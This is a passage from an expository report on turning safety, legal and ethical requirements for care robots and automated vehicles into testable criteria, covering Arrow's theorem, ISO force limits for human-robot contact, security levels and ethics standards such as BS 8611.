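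Consent is harder to test because a microphone records the same "yes" from a user who understands what she is agreeing to and from one who is afraid of losing the robot. Calinescu and colleagues also point out that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot senses and decides within fractions of a second. A test therefore has to specify how long a "yes" lasts, and an old "yes" is weak evidence of what the user wants now.

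The premise about tests largely holds for safety and security requirements. For legal and ethical requirements, one can defend the weaker claim that almost any of them can have a useful test, as long as a court, a regulator or the user can still overrule the result.

### Comparing what is at stake

Suppose a user has fallen and the robot can either stream video to an emergency operator, which brings help in 10 minutes, or call without video, which brings help in 20. A reasonable person might judge that neither option is better. If the options were equally good, a small improvement to one should make it better than the other. But that person would probably hesitate just as much if streaming video brought help ten seconds sooner, so the options were not equal.

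Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls such options incommensurable. His test is that neither option is better than the other, and some third option is better than one of them but not the other. A weighted sum can't represent this, because two totals are either equal or one is larger. A rulebook can, as in Censi and colleagues' example of a car avoiding an obstacle. The path that stays in the car's lane isn't ranked against either of the two paths that leave it, although the shorter of those two is better than the longer.

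The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) that people can compare many of these options after all. She starts with a version of the video option that is clearly worse than the call, for example because help takes three hours, and improves it a second at a time until help arrives in 10 minutes. She finds it implausible that one tiny improvement could turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. She concludes that the original options are comparable but "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Critics reply that similar reasoning would show that removing single grains never turns a heap of sand into something else. John Broome, for instance, thinks that in such cases it is vague which option is better.

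A robot's designer doesn't need to settle this dispute. On any of these views, more facts about falls or cameras would not reveal a single right answer, and the robot still has to act. Censi and colleagues report that developers at nuTonomy resolved the remaining ambiguities in the rulebook until it ranked everything. A private company therefore makes the last choices unless somebody else makes them first.

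Such a choice can be arbitrary, but it has to be stable. Suppose a car takes the shorter of two paths outside its lane. One software update switches it to a path inside the lane, and the next switches it to the longer path outside. Neither update picks a path that ranks below the one it replaces, yet the car ends up with a path that ranks below its original one. Developers can prevent this by recording the first choice as a new priority and applying it from then on.

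The premise about comparison holds in extreme cases. Almost everyone would agree that sending a doctor one blurred image is acceptable if it spares the user a night on the floor, and that permanently filming her bathroom to save one second is not. Somebody has to decide the cases in between, and how many there are depends on the requirements and on whom one asks.

### Combining many rankings into one

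A company might hope to avoid weights by counting requirements, so that the robot prefers whichever of two responses more requirements favour. Suppose the fallen user refuses all help. The company promised in her contract to text her daughter after any fall. A statute forbids streaming images without the user's consent. She would now prefer that nobody knew, and she would rather be seen by a stranger than worry her daughter.

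| Requirement | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: help comes soon | Video to operator | Text to daughter | Tell nobody |
| Legal: contract and privacy statute | Text to daughter | Tell nobody | Video to operator |
| Ethical: her present wishes | Tell nobody | Video to operator | Text to daughter |

The legal ranking assumes that the text breaks neither obligation, silence breaks the contract, and the video breaks both. The video beats the text by two requirements to one, the text beats silence by the same margin, and silence beats the video by the same margin, so the comparisons go in a circle. If the software compares two responses and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. The programmer therefore unknowingly chooses the robot's action by choosing the order of comparison.

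Giving safety extra votes doesn't help much. With two votes out of four, the video beats the text and the text beats silence, but the video and silence tie. With three votes out of five, safety always has a majority, so the other requirements matter only when two options are equally safe.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles among voters in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states it using five conditions, which are easy to restate for requirements instead of people.

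| Condition | Meaning for requirements |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works for every possible combination of rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle |
| Weak Pareto | If every requirement favours *x* over *y*, so does the result |
| Non-dictatorship | No single requirement prevails every time it favours one option over another |
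| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each requirement ranks *x* against *y* |

Arrow's theorem states that no procedure meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. The methods for weighing and ranking rules avoid this result in different ways. In a lexicographic order, the highest rule is a dictator in Arrow's sense. A rulebook with unranked rules doesn't always produce a complete ranking. A weighted sum falls outside the theorem because it uses violation scores, and the procedures in Arrow's theorem use only rankings.

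A dictator, meaning one requirement that always overrides the others, is much less objectionable among requirements than among people, because a lane-keeping rule has no right to an equal say. It can still be a bad idea. For example, if avoiding risk always came first, a robot might never leave its charging station.

Engineers disagree about whether Arrow's theorem applies to criteria as it does to voters. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that it applies only indirectly to engineering design. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, reviews their argument and the reply by Maarten Franssen, who thinks the theorem applies fully because choosing by several criteria has the same structure as choosing by several voters.

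Scott and Antonsson argued mainly that nearly all engineering requirements call for less of something, more of something, or closeness to a target. Such rankings are single-peaked, meaning that options get worse the further they are from an ideal point in either direction. If an odd number of rankings are single-peaked along the same scale, majority comparison can't place A above B, B above C, and C above A.

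Gaertner's counterexample has four designs, *a* to *d*, in order of increasing power. By weight, the order from best to worst is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. By power-to-weight ratio it is *c*, *b*, *d*, *a*, and by cost it is *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*. Design *a* beats *b* on two of the three criteria, *b* beats *d* on two, and *d* beats *a* on two. Each criterion is simple on its own scale, but the designs fall in a different order on each scale. Safety, privacy and cost have no common scale either, so Scott and Antonsson's point is little help with a robot's specification.

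The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more promising objection from Susan Hurley. A voter can change her mind about the options, but a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. A procedure for combining criteria therefore doesn't need to handle every possible combination of rankings.

However, related theorems need only one combination of rankings. They replace independence with the assumption that if the requirements rank two pairs of options in the same pattern, the procedure must treat both pairs alike. Suppose safety favours a phone call and privacy favours silence in two cases, one where the call would save a life and another where it would prevent a bruise. A procedure that receives only rankings can't distinguish these cases, but a sensible specification would. The impossibility comes largely from discarding information about how much is at stake.

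Some ways of using more information are worse than others. Some engineers have recommended a method equivalent to the Borda count, which awards points for each option's position in each ranking. Suppose one requirement puts A above B and two put B above A. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins by 5 to 4. Now add options C and D, which are worse than A on every requirement. The first requirement ranks them between A and B, and the other two rank them last. With points now running from four for first place to one for last, A wins by 10 to 9, so somebody could change what the robot does by adding two responses that it should never choose.

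Alternatively, an assessor could grade each response under each requirement as good, acceptable, poor or unacceptable, and the robot could choose the response with the best median grade. This method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions that take grades as input. Suppose the text to the daughter is graded acceptable for safety, good legally and unacceptable ethically. Its median grade is "acceptable", so the robot chooses it if the other two responses have a median of "poor". But the median ignores how bad the lowest grade is, so the robot could also choose a response that is unacceptable for safety. The grades must also mean roughly the same thing under every requirement, because otherwise a result similar to Arrow's applies.

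Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of people's preferences precisely isn't enough, because those strengths also have to be comparable between people. For requirements, this means deciding how many minutes of delay are as bad as one minute of video, which people often can't do. The premise about a sound procedure therefore holds where the scores are measurable and comparable, and an authority has to decide the other cases.

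That authority may consist of many people with different rankings, and Hurley's objection doesn't apply to them because they can change their minds. Giving them a question with a numerical answer helps. Suppose five people must decide how long a robot should wait after a conscious user refuses an ambulance, and their preferred waits are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10 minutes. If each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal, a pattern called single-peaked, a wait of 2 minutes beats every alternative in a majority vote. Asking the same people to rank safety, privacy and autonomy could easily produce a circle, such as a majority preferring safety to privacy, privacy to autonomy, and autonomy to safety. The encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's rankings closer to a single-peaked pattern.

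### Keeping the ranking across contexts

An ambulance on an emergency call may drive against the traffic, while an ordinary car in a hurry may not. Chang and colleagues treat this as a change of ranking, in which progress towards the destination moves above the rules of the road. They also say that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance, and a car at a crowded junction to making its intentions clear.

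They also measured how much context matters. Their fixed ranking put collisions and similar dangers first, followed by road rules, clearance from other vehicles, predictability and precautions. It matched the majority's preference for about 81% of the pairs of paths, which is respectable because the typical individual in the study did so only about 84% of the time.

When Chang and colleagues chose a separate ranking for each of the 92 traffic scenarios, keeping the most serious dangers first, agreement rose to 86%. Some of that gain is probably illusory, because the four remaining groups of rules can be ordered in 24 ways, and the researchers picked the best order for each scenario using the same preferences they then scored it on.

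In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The fixed ranking favoured swerving to keep more distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues' tuned ranking put predictability above distance for this scenario. They also suggest that the distance rule may be at fault, and that it should distinguish gaps the car closes from gaps others close. Such a rule might have made the new ranking unnecessary.

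In principle, designers can always combine several rankings into one. For each context, they copy every rule, make the copies score zero in all other contexts, and rank them in the order that suits that context. An ambulance on an emergency call then follows the emergency copies, because all the other copies score zero. This works only if the robot can't change the context through its own choices. If the context were defined as "siren on", an ambulance could avoid a rule by switching on its siren.

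The resulting list is long. With ten contexts, Chang and colleagues' 19 rules would become 190, and someone would have to define every context. Germany's traffic code, for example, exempts ambulances when they must hurry to save a life or prevent serious harm to health, but requires them to use the exemption with due regard for public safety. "Due regard" is as open-ended as "reasonable". The premise about contexts is still correct about form, since one list can hold everything. But it is unrealistic to expect a short list that never needs revision, for the same reason that nobody can list every defeater in advance.

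### The German rules

Germany has written part of a ranking into law. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. Under these rules, human life comes before animals and property when harm is unavoidable. The commission prohibited distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex, and offsetting one victim against another. It thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It concluded that real dilemmas between one life and another depend too heavily on the situation to be standardised.

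A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act turned some of these rules into conditions for driverless vehicles. A vehicle's accident-avoidance system must consider how important the interests at stake are, putting human life first. If it can't avoid endangering someone's life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The statute doesn't address the number of victims or rank the interests below human life.

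This ranking avoids some of the problems of a strict order because its scope is so limited. Human life takes priority only once harm has become unavoidable, so the rule doesn't require a car to stay parked to avoid all risk. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must bring itself to a state of minimal risk and propose manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. The vehicle therefore doesn't need a ranking of progress against lane rules when a broken-down lorry blocks its way and passing would mean crossing a solid line.

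Even the ban on weighing personal characteristics can be hard to obey, because a formula can be biased unintentionally. Chang and colleagues score a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist by kinetic energy, so their formula, like Censi and colleagues', treats hitting a child as less serious than hitting an adult. A court would have to decide whether such a formula breaks the German statute. Scoring the collision by speed at impact instead would avoid the problem.

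### What people say they prefer

The largest survey of such choices is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decided whom a car with failed brakes should hit. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions in *Nature* in 2018. Players tended to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere.

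The first of these preferences agrees with the German rules, but the rules forbid giving priority to the young. This conflict doesn't show that the commission made a mistake, because it set out to protect people's equal standing, and a right to equal treatment would offer little protection if a majority could vote it away. The players were also volunteers, and they chose between certain deaths where a real car could only estimate the risks. Surveyed preferences about ordinary manoeuvres, such as those Chang and colleagues used, are more relevant to what a car does every day.

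People's answers also depend on whether they are choosing for themselves or for others. In a 2016 study in *Science*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred cars that would protect their passengers for themselves. Surveying people as citizens could therefore support a different ranking from surveying the same people as customers.

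### Asking the people affected

Another approach is to consult the people whose interests conflict. Townsend and colleagues include such dialogue in their method for writing rules, but they don't assume it will produce agreement. They think it gives the result legitimacy, even though it may expose deeper disagreements than anyone expected. They also don't think leaving a hard moral question to a machine would resolve it, because people would then argue about the machine's right to decide.

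The robot can also ask its user how to resolve a conflict during use. Calinescu and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal in which the person and the machine interact to resolve conflicts between norms. This makes most sense when the competing interests all belong to one person. If a user's privacy conflicts with her own comfort, and the two options are on a par, it is better for her to choose than for a developer to choose for her.

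But a user who has fallen may be unconscious, confused or in pain, and a car has no time to ask anyone before a crash. An abusive relative could also answer for her. The company can avoid some of these problems by asking during set-up how long the robot should wait if she falls and refuses help. A regulator could set the permitted range, for example zero to five minutes, and the user could choose within it. The specification would still need a rule for what the robot does if she changes her mind after falling.

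Consultation justifies a ranking least well when the ranking could harm people who were not consulted. In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" with which passengers would set how a car weighs their own lives against those of others. Given Bonnefon and colleagues' findings, many passengers would probably set it to favour themselves, and the pedestrians in front of the car would have no say. A care robot raises a milder version of the same problem, since its user can agree to be filmed herself but cannot agree for a visiting friend.

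## Safety and security standards: from hazards to measured limits

People who disagree about how to rank safety against privacy may still agree on a limit for how hard a robot can hit someone. Engineers have turned more safety requirements into tests than any other kind of requirement. For example, when a robot arm could strike a person's hand, published standards cover every step from the risk assessment to the force measurement that determines whether the arm passes.

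The main standard is ISO 10218 on industrial robots, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the program. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be designed and tested as collaborative. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots illustrates this by asking whether a force-limited robot would be acceptable if it were handling a knife.

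### From a hazard to a force limit

Suppose a robot arm passes parts to a worker at a bench. The engineers first list the ways it could hit her. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, suggests some typical cases, such as reaching in by reflex, leaning over to watch, or grabbing a falling part. For each case, the engineers note which part of her body the arm would hit and whether it could trap that part. ISO calls a contact transient if the body part can recoil, and quasi-static if the robot can clamp it against something.

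The engineers then remove as many of these contacts as they can. They can round the edges, add padding, and keep large movements away from her head. DGUV wants the layout to rule out any contact with the eyes or larynx. Some contact with the hands and forearms usually remains possible, so the engineers need a limit for it.

ISO first published such limits in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. It limits both force and pressure, because a sharp edge can injure someone with little force. The force limit for the hand is 280 newtons during the first half second of contact and 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, after that. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 adopts the limits unchanged. The annex is "informative", so it offers guidance and a company may justify other values.

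### From a force limit to a speed

The arm must be slow enough before it touches anyone, so engineers need to convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues set out a derivation that treats the arm and the hand as two masses, *m*_R and *m*_H, with a spring of stiffness *k* between them to represent the soft tissue.

The arm hits a resting hand at speed *v* and compresses the tissue until both move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is *m*_R*v*/(*m*_R + *m*_H). By then, the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μ*v*², where 1/μ = 1/*m*_R + 1/*m*_H. The tissue has stored this energy, which for a spring pushing back with force *F* equals *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

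*v*_max = *F*_max/√(μ*k*)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists ISO's values for the human hand as a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. ISO estimates a robot arm's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an estimated effective mass of 12 kilograms.

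| Contact | Force limit | μ | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand that can recoil | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Hand against a table, first impact | 280 N | 12 kg | 0.30 m/s |
| Face, at the basic limit | 65 N | 3.2 kg | 0.13 m/s |

The speeds are relative to the person, so if the worker reaches towards the arm at 1 metre per second, the arm may move towards her hand at no more than 0.35 metres per second.

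For the hand against a table, the calculation follows Zanella and colleagues, who treat a trapped hand as infinitely heavy because it can't recoil. ISO/TS 15066 instead lowers the force limit to 140 newtons without changing the masses, which gives a speed limit of 0.68 metres per second. In the two-mass model, an arm moving at that speed would hit a trapped hand with a force of about 640 newtons, more than twice even the limit for brief contact.

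Other researchers think the formula is too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speeds "severely conservative", partly because ISO assumes the arm and the hand do not rebound. Zanella and colleagues reply that rebound is irrelevant because the force peaks before the rebound begins.

The two papers agree that ISO often overestimates the arm's effective mass, but Zanella and colleagues add that it underestimates the mass in some positions, which is dangerous. The error matters more when the hand is trapped than when it is free. Doubling the arm's mass to 24 kilograms cuts the speed limit for a trapped hand from 0.30 to 0.21 metres per second, but barely changes the limit for a free hand, from 1.35 to 1.34.

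### Measuring the impact

Because the model is simple, DGUV expects companies to measure the contacts that their risk assessment identifies, unless they already have reliable data. The robot strikes a device containing a spring as stiff as the body part. For the hand, the stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, as in the formula. The device records the force at least 1,000 times a second, and a filter removes frequencies above 100 hertz. The device also measures how the pressure is distributed over the contact area, either at the same time or in a second run.

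The engineers may rely only on speed and force limits that are safety functions. They have to switch off any other limits or assume the worst case, because an ordinary software setting could change or fail later. If either the force or the pressure exceeds its limit, the application fails. The usual remedy is to make the robot slower or weaker. If the pressure is still too high, the engineers have to change the design, for example by padding the gripper. According to Zanella and colleagues, increasing the contact area from 1 to 2 square centimetres doubles the permissible speed.

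This criterion is fully testable, but it involves a questionable choice. DGUV wants the measuring device fixed in place so that results are reproducible, even when the test represents a hand that could recoil. In the two-mass model, the example arm moving at 1.35 metres per second would hit a fixed device with almost 1,300 newtons, so it would meet the limit by calculation but far exceed it in the physical test. Annex N of ISO 10218-2:2025 gives guidance on validating such applications, but it is also only informative.

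DGUV also recommends yearly inspections and new measurements after a program change. A pass therefore applies to a particular arm doing a particular job. A robot that chose its own movements in a kitchen would be much harder to test this way.

### Where the limits came from

DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* traces the limits to a project at its own research institute, whose recommendations ISO later developed into the technical specification. Zanella and colleagues also cite a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. That study didn't test impacts, so the doubling for brief contacts is based on other research.

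Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) give a less favorable account in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, writing that the limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments with human subjects. The two accounts may describe different limits, with the pressure limits coming from Mainz and the force limits from the older survey. ISO warned in 2016 that it expected the values to change.

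Between 2015 and 2019, the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF tested over 100 people, using a pendulum to test impacts and a device that pressed on the skin to test pinching. Its limits for brief contact are 250 newtons for the back of the hand, 360 for the palm and about 400 for the forefinger. By these results, ISO's single limit of 280 newtons is too lenient for the back of the hand and too strict for the palm.

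Behrens and Zimmermann warn against replacing the force limits without also replacing the stiffness values. Their data suggest a stiffness of about 48 newtons per millimetre for the back of the hand once the softest tissue has compressed. In the example, using the new force limit with the old stiffness would lower the speed limit from 1.35 to 1.21 metres per second, while using both new values would raise it to 1.51.

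The new limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the forces recorded. If those forces mark where each volunteer began to feel pain, about three quarters of the volunteers would feel pain at the limit. This may be acceptable for a rare bump at work, but whether it is acceptable is an ethical judgement that more measurements of pain thresholds could not settle.

### How reliable the speed limit has to be

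A speed limit protects the worker only while the machine's controls enforce it. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of those controls, therefore grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
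| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

Engineers determine the required level by asking how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm. If an unrestrained arm could permanently damage the worker's hand, and her hands are near it all day but she can usually pull them away in time, the required level is d.

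DGUV's guidance requires level d and a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. Designers usually achieve this with two channels that check each other. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 no longer requires such redundancy, according to *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article from the chip maker Analog Devices by a member of the ISO committee. The committee set a maximum of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which a single channel with good diagnostics can achieve.

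That is one failure in about 258 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 10,000 robots running day and night would still have about 39 failures a year. Most of these would injure nobody, because for an injury to happen, the arm would also have to move too fast and hit someone before anyone noticed the fault.

According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. It also makes allowances for small robots that weigh less than 10 kilograms, move at less than 250 millimetres per second and exert less than 50 newtons.

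Failure rates work well for components that wear out at random, but they are much less informative about design mistakes, because a programming error occurs every time the conditions for it arise. The committee member argues that in complex technology, these systematic faults are a greater concern than random hardware failures. Standards address them mainly by prescribing how engineers develop and check the software, so even this numerical field relies partly on process rules.

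### Why a security level is a different kind of claim

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, also uses levels. Each one describes an attacker.

| Security level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A sophisticated attack with moderate resources and specialist knowledge of control systems |
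| 4 | A sophisticated attack with specialist knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation |

The series divides security into seven areas, such as user authentication, system integrity and data confidentiality, and a system can need a different level in each. For each level, it lists technical measures that an assessor can check. The assessor can confirm that the measures are present, but can only predict whether they will stop an attacker of the stated kind, because such an attacker may not have tried yet.

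A security level cannot be converted into a number of failures per hour, because attacks do not behave like random faults. Redundancy protects against random faults because they seldom occur in two separate channels at once, but an attacker who finds a software flaw in one channel can also use it on the other if both run the same code. A random fault also disables only one robot at a time, while a single flaw may give an attacker access to a whole fleet within hours. Test data are also harder to interpret for security. A million hours of trouble-free operation is good evidence that a relay is reliable, but it is poor evidence that a password is secure, since the password may never have been attacked during that time.

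Unlike a claim about metal fatigue, a security claim can also become false without any change to the robot. Suppose breaking into a robot arm takes a specialist several months. If she then publishes a program that does it in a minute, the same arm has to resist people with no special skill.

The force test also depends on security. If an intruder raises the example arm's speed limit from 1.35 to 2.5 metres per second, the speed monitor could work perfectly but enforce the wrong limit, and the predicted force on a free hand would rise from 280 to almost 520 newtons.

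The 2025 edition only partly addresses this risk. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), adds cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". According to the ELE Times article, companies must now carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment. For this, the standard refers to IEC TS 63074, which refers to IEC 62443. The committee member would have liked more emphasis on complying with IEC 62443 itself, and his account mentions no minimum security level. The committee is working on further guidance, ISO 20218-3.

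A joint analysis of safety and security would catch the altered speed limit, but it might miss a stranger who watches the worker through the robot's camera without moving the robot, because that intrusion is a security failure with no safety consequence.

### Robots outside the factory

ISO 10218 applies to workplaces where the public is excluded and the people near the robot are working adults. BSI's edition of Part 2 explicitly excludes consumer products, healthcare, service robots that the public can approach, and the lifting of people. A company therefore can't use the standard to show that a home-care robot is safe, even if the robot has an industrial arm.

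The contact limits have the same gap. Mainz tested healthy adults, and Behrens and Zimmermann wanted to describe people of working age. An 85-year-old who takes blood thinners may bruise badly at a force that a factory worker would barely notice, and a child has smaller bones. The formula would work for both with the right values, but measuring pain and injury in frail people and children is itself ethically difficult.

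ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, covers mobile servants such as the ALMI robot, devices that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices, toys and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres per hour. It applies the same method of finding hazards, reducing risks and checking the result. An accompanying technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1, describes test methods. Because the robots and their users vary so much, manufacturers have to justify more of the limits through their own risk assessments. The robot committee has been preparing a revision that widens the scope to service robots in general.

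### Robots that balance

The contact limits also assume that a controller can keep an arm below a chosen speed, but when a humanoid loses its balance, gravity determines how fast it falls. If a rigid pole 1.63 metres tall, the height of the average humanoid, toppled over, its tip would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, five times the example limit for a free hand. A real humanoid would bend and might slow its fall, but a speed setting cannot guarantee a gentle impact.

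The IEEE study group's 2025 report on humanoids examined three gaps in the standards: classification, stability and human interaction. Prather and Keller counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. These models combine features of nearly every existing category of robot. Without a shared classification, different standards bodies could write conflicting requirements for the same machine. The group wants the classification to establish what a given humanoid should be able to do and which standards apply to it.

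On stability, the report calls for performance measures and safety tests designed for robots that balance actively, and treats the lack of these as the main barrier to wider use. It proposes that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. This division is sensible, but it would make each body depend on the others' schedules, because a threshold for stability is useless until someone has defined what to measure.

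The group notes that future humanoids will touch and hold people, for instance to help someone out of bed. This goes beyond the present standard for collaborative applications, which treats contact mainly as something to minimise. The group also wants guidance on how safe people feel around humanoids and how humanoids change the way people work. It warns that a lifelike body encourages people to expect more understanding than the robot has.

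ISO 25785-1 will cover the safety of industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs, wheels or something else. It was at the working-draft stage in 2025, and ISO expects to publish it in 2028. Because its scope is industrial, it won't set requirements for humanoids in homes, although its tests for falling and stopping could be a useful starting point.

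IEEE also has newer projects on embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body) and on physical AI in manufacturing. An IEEE project authorizes a working group to draft a standard. A manufacturer can't claim to comply with the standard until the draft has passed a ballot and IEEE has published it.

### Ethical and legal matters outside these standards

A force limit applies whether or not the person has agreed to be touched. A care robot could push an unwilling user's hand away from the biscuit tin with a force of 50 newtons and stay well within ISO's limit for the hand. A test for consent would need to observe what the user said or did beforehand, which a force-measuring device cannot record.

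The contact limits apply to each contact separately, so a robot arm that bumps a worker two hundred times a day passes if every contact stays just below the limit. DGUV says companies should keep contacts to a minimum but doesn't set a maximum number. It also asks employers to consider psychological hazards, but sets no limit that an inspector could apply.

The standards also don't cover who pays when a compliant robot injures someone, or how long a company may keep recordings of a worker's movements. BSI warns in its edition that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations" and notes that other European laws may apply to the same product.

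Prather and Keller list misplaced trust, emotional dependence and surveillance among the risks of humanoids, particularly in healthcare and the care of children and older people. They present these as subjects for future standards. Nobody has yet agreed on a unit for measuring emotional dependence, comparable to the newton for force, or on how much dependence would be too much for a lonely user who says the robot makes her happy.

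## Ethics standards: from values to assessment criteria

Standards bodies can't set limits on ethical harms such as deception and dependence as they do for force, because these harms have no unit of measurement, so they have given assessors other things to check. Under the British guide BS 8611, an assessor checks how the designers dealt with a list of ethical hazards. IEEE 7000 covers the steps designers took to turn people's values into requirements, and IEEE 7001 covers features that let people see what a robot is doing and why. Under the German specification VDE SPEC 90012, an assessor grades up to 53 aspects of a product and its development on a scale from A to G.

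The ethical requirement that a home-care robot must not deceive its user about being a machine shows how far apart these results are.

### Treating ethical harm like a safety hazard

BSI published BS 8611 in 2016. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. By contrast, ISO 13482, on personal care robots, includes hazards such as battery charging and incorrect autonomous decisions but no ethical hazards, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020).

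BS 8611 defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is something that could cause such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The 2016 edition describes 20 hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction and loss of privacy.

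As in a safety assessment, designers estimate the risk of each hazard, choose a measure to reduce that risk, and decide how to verify that the measure works. The summary on StandICT.eu explains that safety is part of ethical design because most physical hazards also cause fear and stress. Even a robot arm that stays within every force limit could terrify the person it is dressing.

BS 8611 is guidance, so a robot cannot pass or fail it. But an assessor can check whether the designers considered each relevant hazard, gave reasons for their estimates, and carried out their planned verification. BSI replaced the 2016 edition in March 2023, and the new edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), still gives guidance on identifying potential ethical harm.

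Winfield and Winkle tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras, a chatbot and an internet connection. Its child-minder function lets parents watch, listen and speak through the bear. Three of Winfield and Winkle's entries concern people's false beliefs about RoboTed.

| Hazard | Risk | Level | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception of the child | She believes that the bear has feelings for her | Medium | The chatbot avoids language that suggests feelings |
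| Overtrust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | The bear signals child-minder mode and uses the parents' own voice |
| Overtrust by the parents | They come to rely on the bear to mind her | High | The designers remove the child-minder function |

The table has no column for verification, the step that would turn an entry into a testable criterion. For the chatbot, an assessor could search a thousand conversations for sentences such as "I like you". That would show whether the measure had been implemented, but not whether it had removed the risk, because a child may well believe that a bear loves her if it recognises her face and responds to her hugs. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the process is subjective and that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as overtrust.

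The second row also matters for the home-care robot. If a human operator sometimes speaks through it, a notice reading "I am a machine" will be misleading at those times. The designers would have to require that the user can always tell whether she is talking to software or to a person.

In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) applied similar ideas to ARI, a real humanoid robot. They adapted HAZOP, an established technique for finding safety hazards, in which a group combines each function of a system with guide words such as "more", "late" and "opposite". The group might ask, for example, what would happen if the robot had more autonomy than its user expected. The group considered three functions: reminding the user to take her medicine, offering a video call when she seems lonely, and coaching her through stretching exercises.

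For the video-call function alone, they recorded eleven ethical hazards, two of which were missing from BS 8611. One of these two was that a user might start to doubt her own feelings because the robot kept telling her she seemed lonely. Winfield and Winkle had also found hazards missing from BS 8611, including weak security and the absence of a data log. BS 8611's list is therefore a good starting point, but a team that relies on it alone will probably miss some hazards.

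Menon and colleagues also recorded deception, but meant something different by it. In their scenario, ARI has learned when the user doesn't want to be monitored, so she sometimes believes it is monitoring her when it isn't. A user who relies on the robot to detect a fall could be badly hurt by that mistake, even if she knows ARI is a machine.

This is thin evidence about how well ethical hazard analysis works. RoboTed doesn't exist, and the five people who assessed ARI were the paper's own authors, two of whom took part online. They worked as one group, and their tables list hazards without risk levels, so the study can't show whether separate teams would find the same hazards or rate them alike. The paper comes closest to reporting disagreement when it discusses three of the less obvious hazards. It says in one place that a majority of the participants thought they would probably have missed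 these without the method, and in another that all of them thought so.

### From stakeholders' values to requirements

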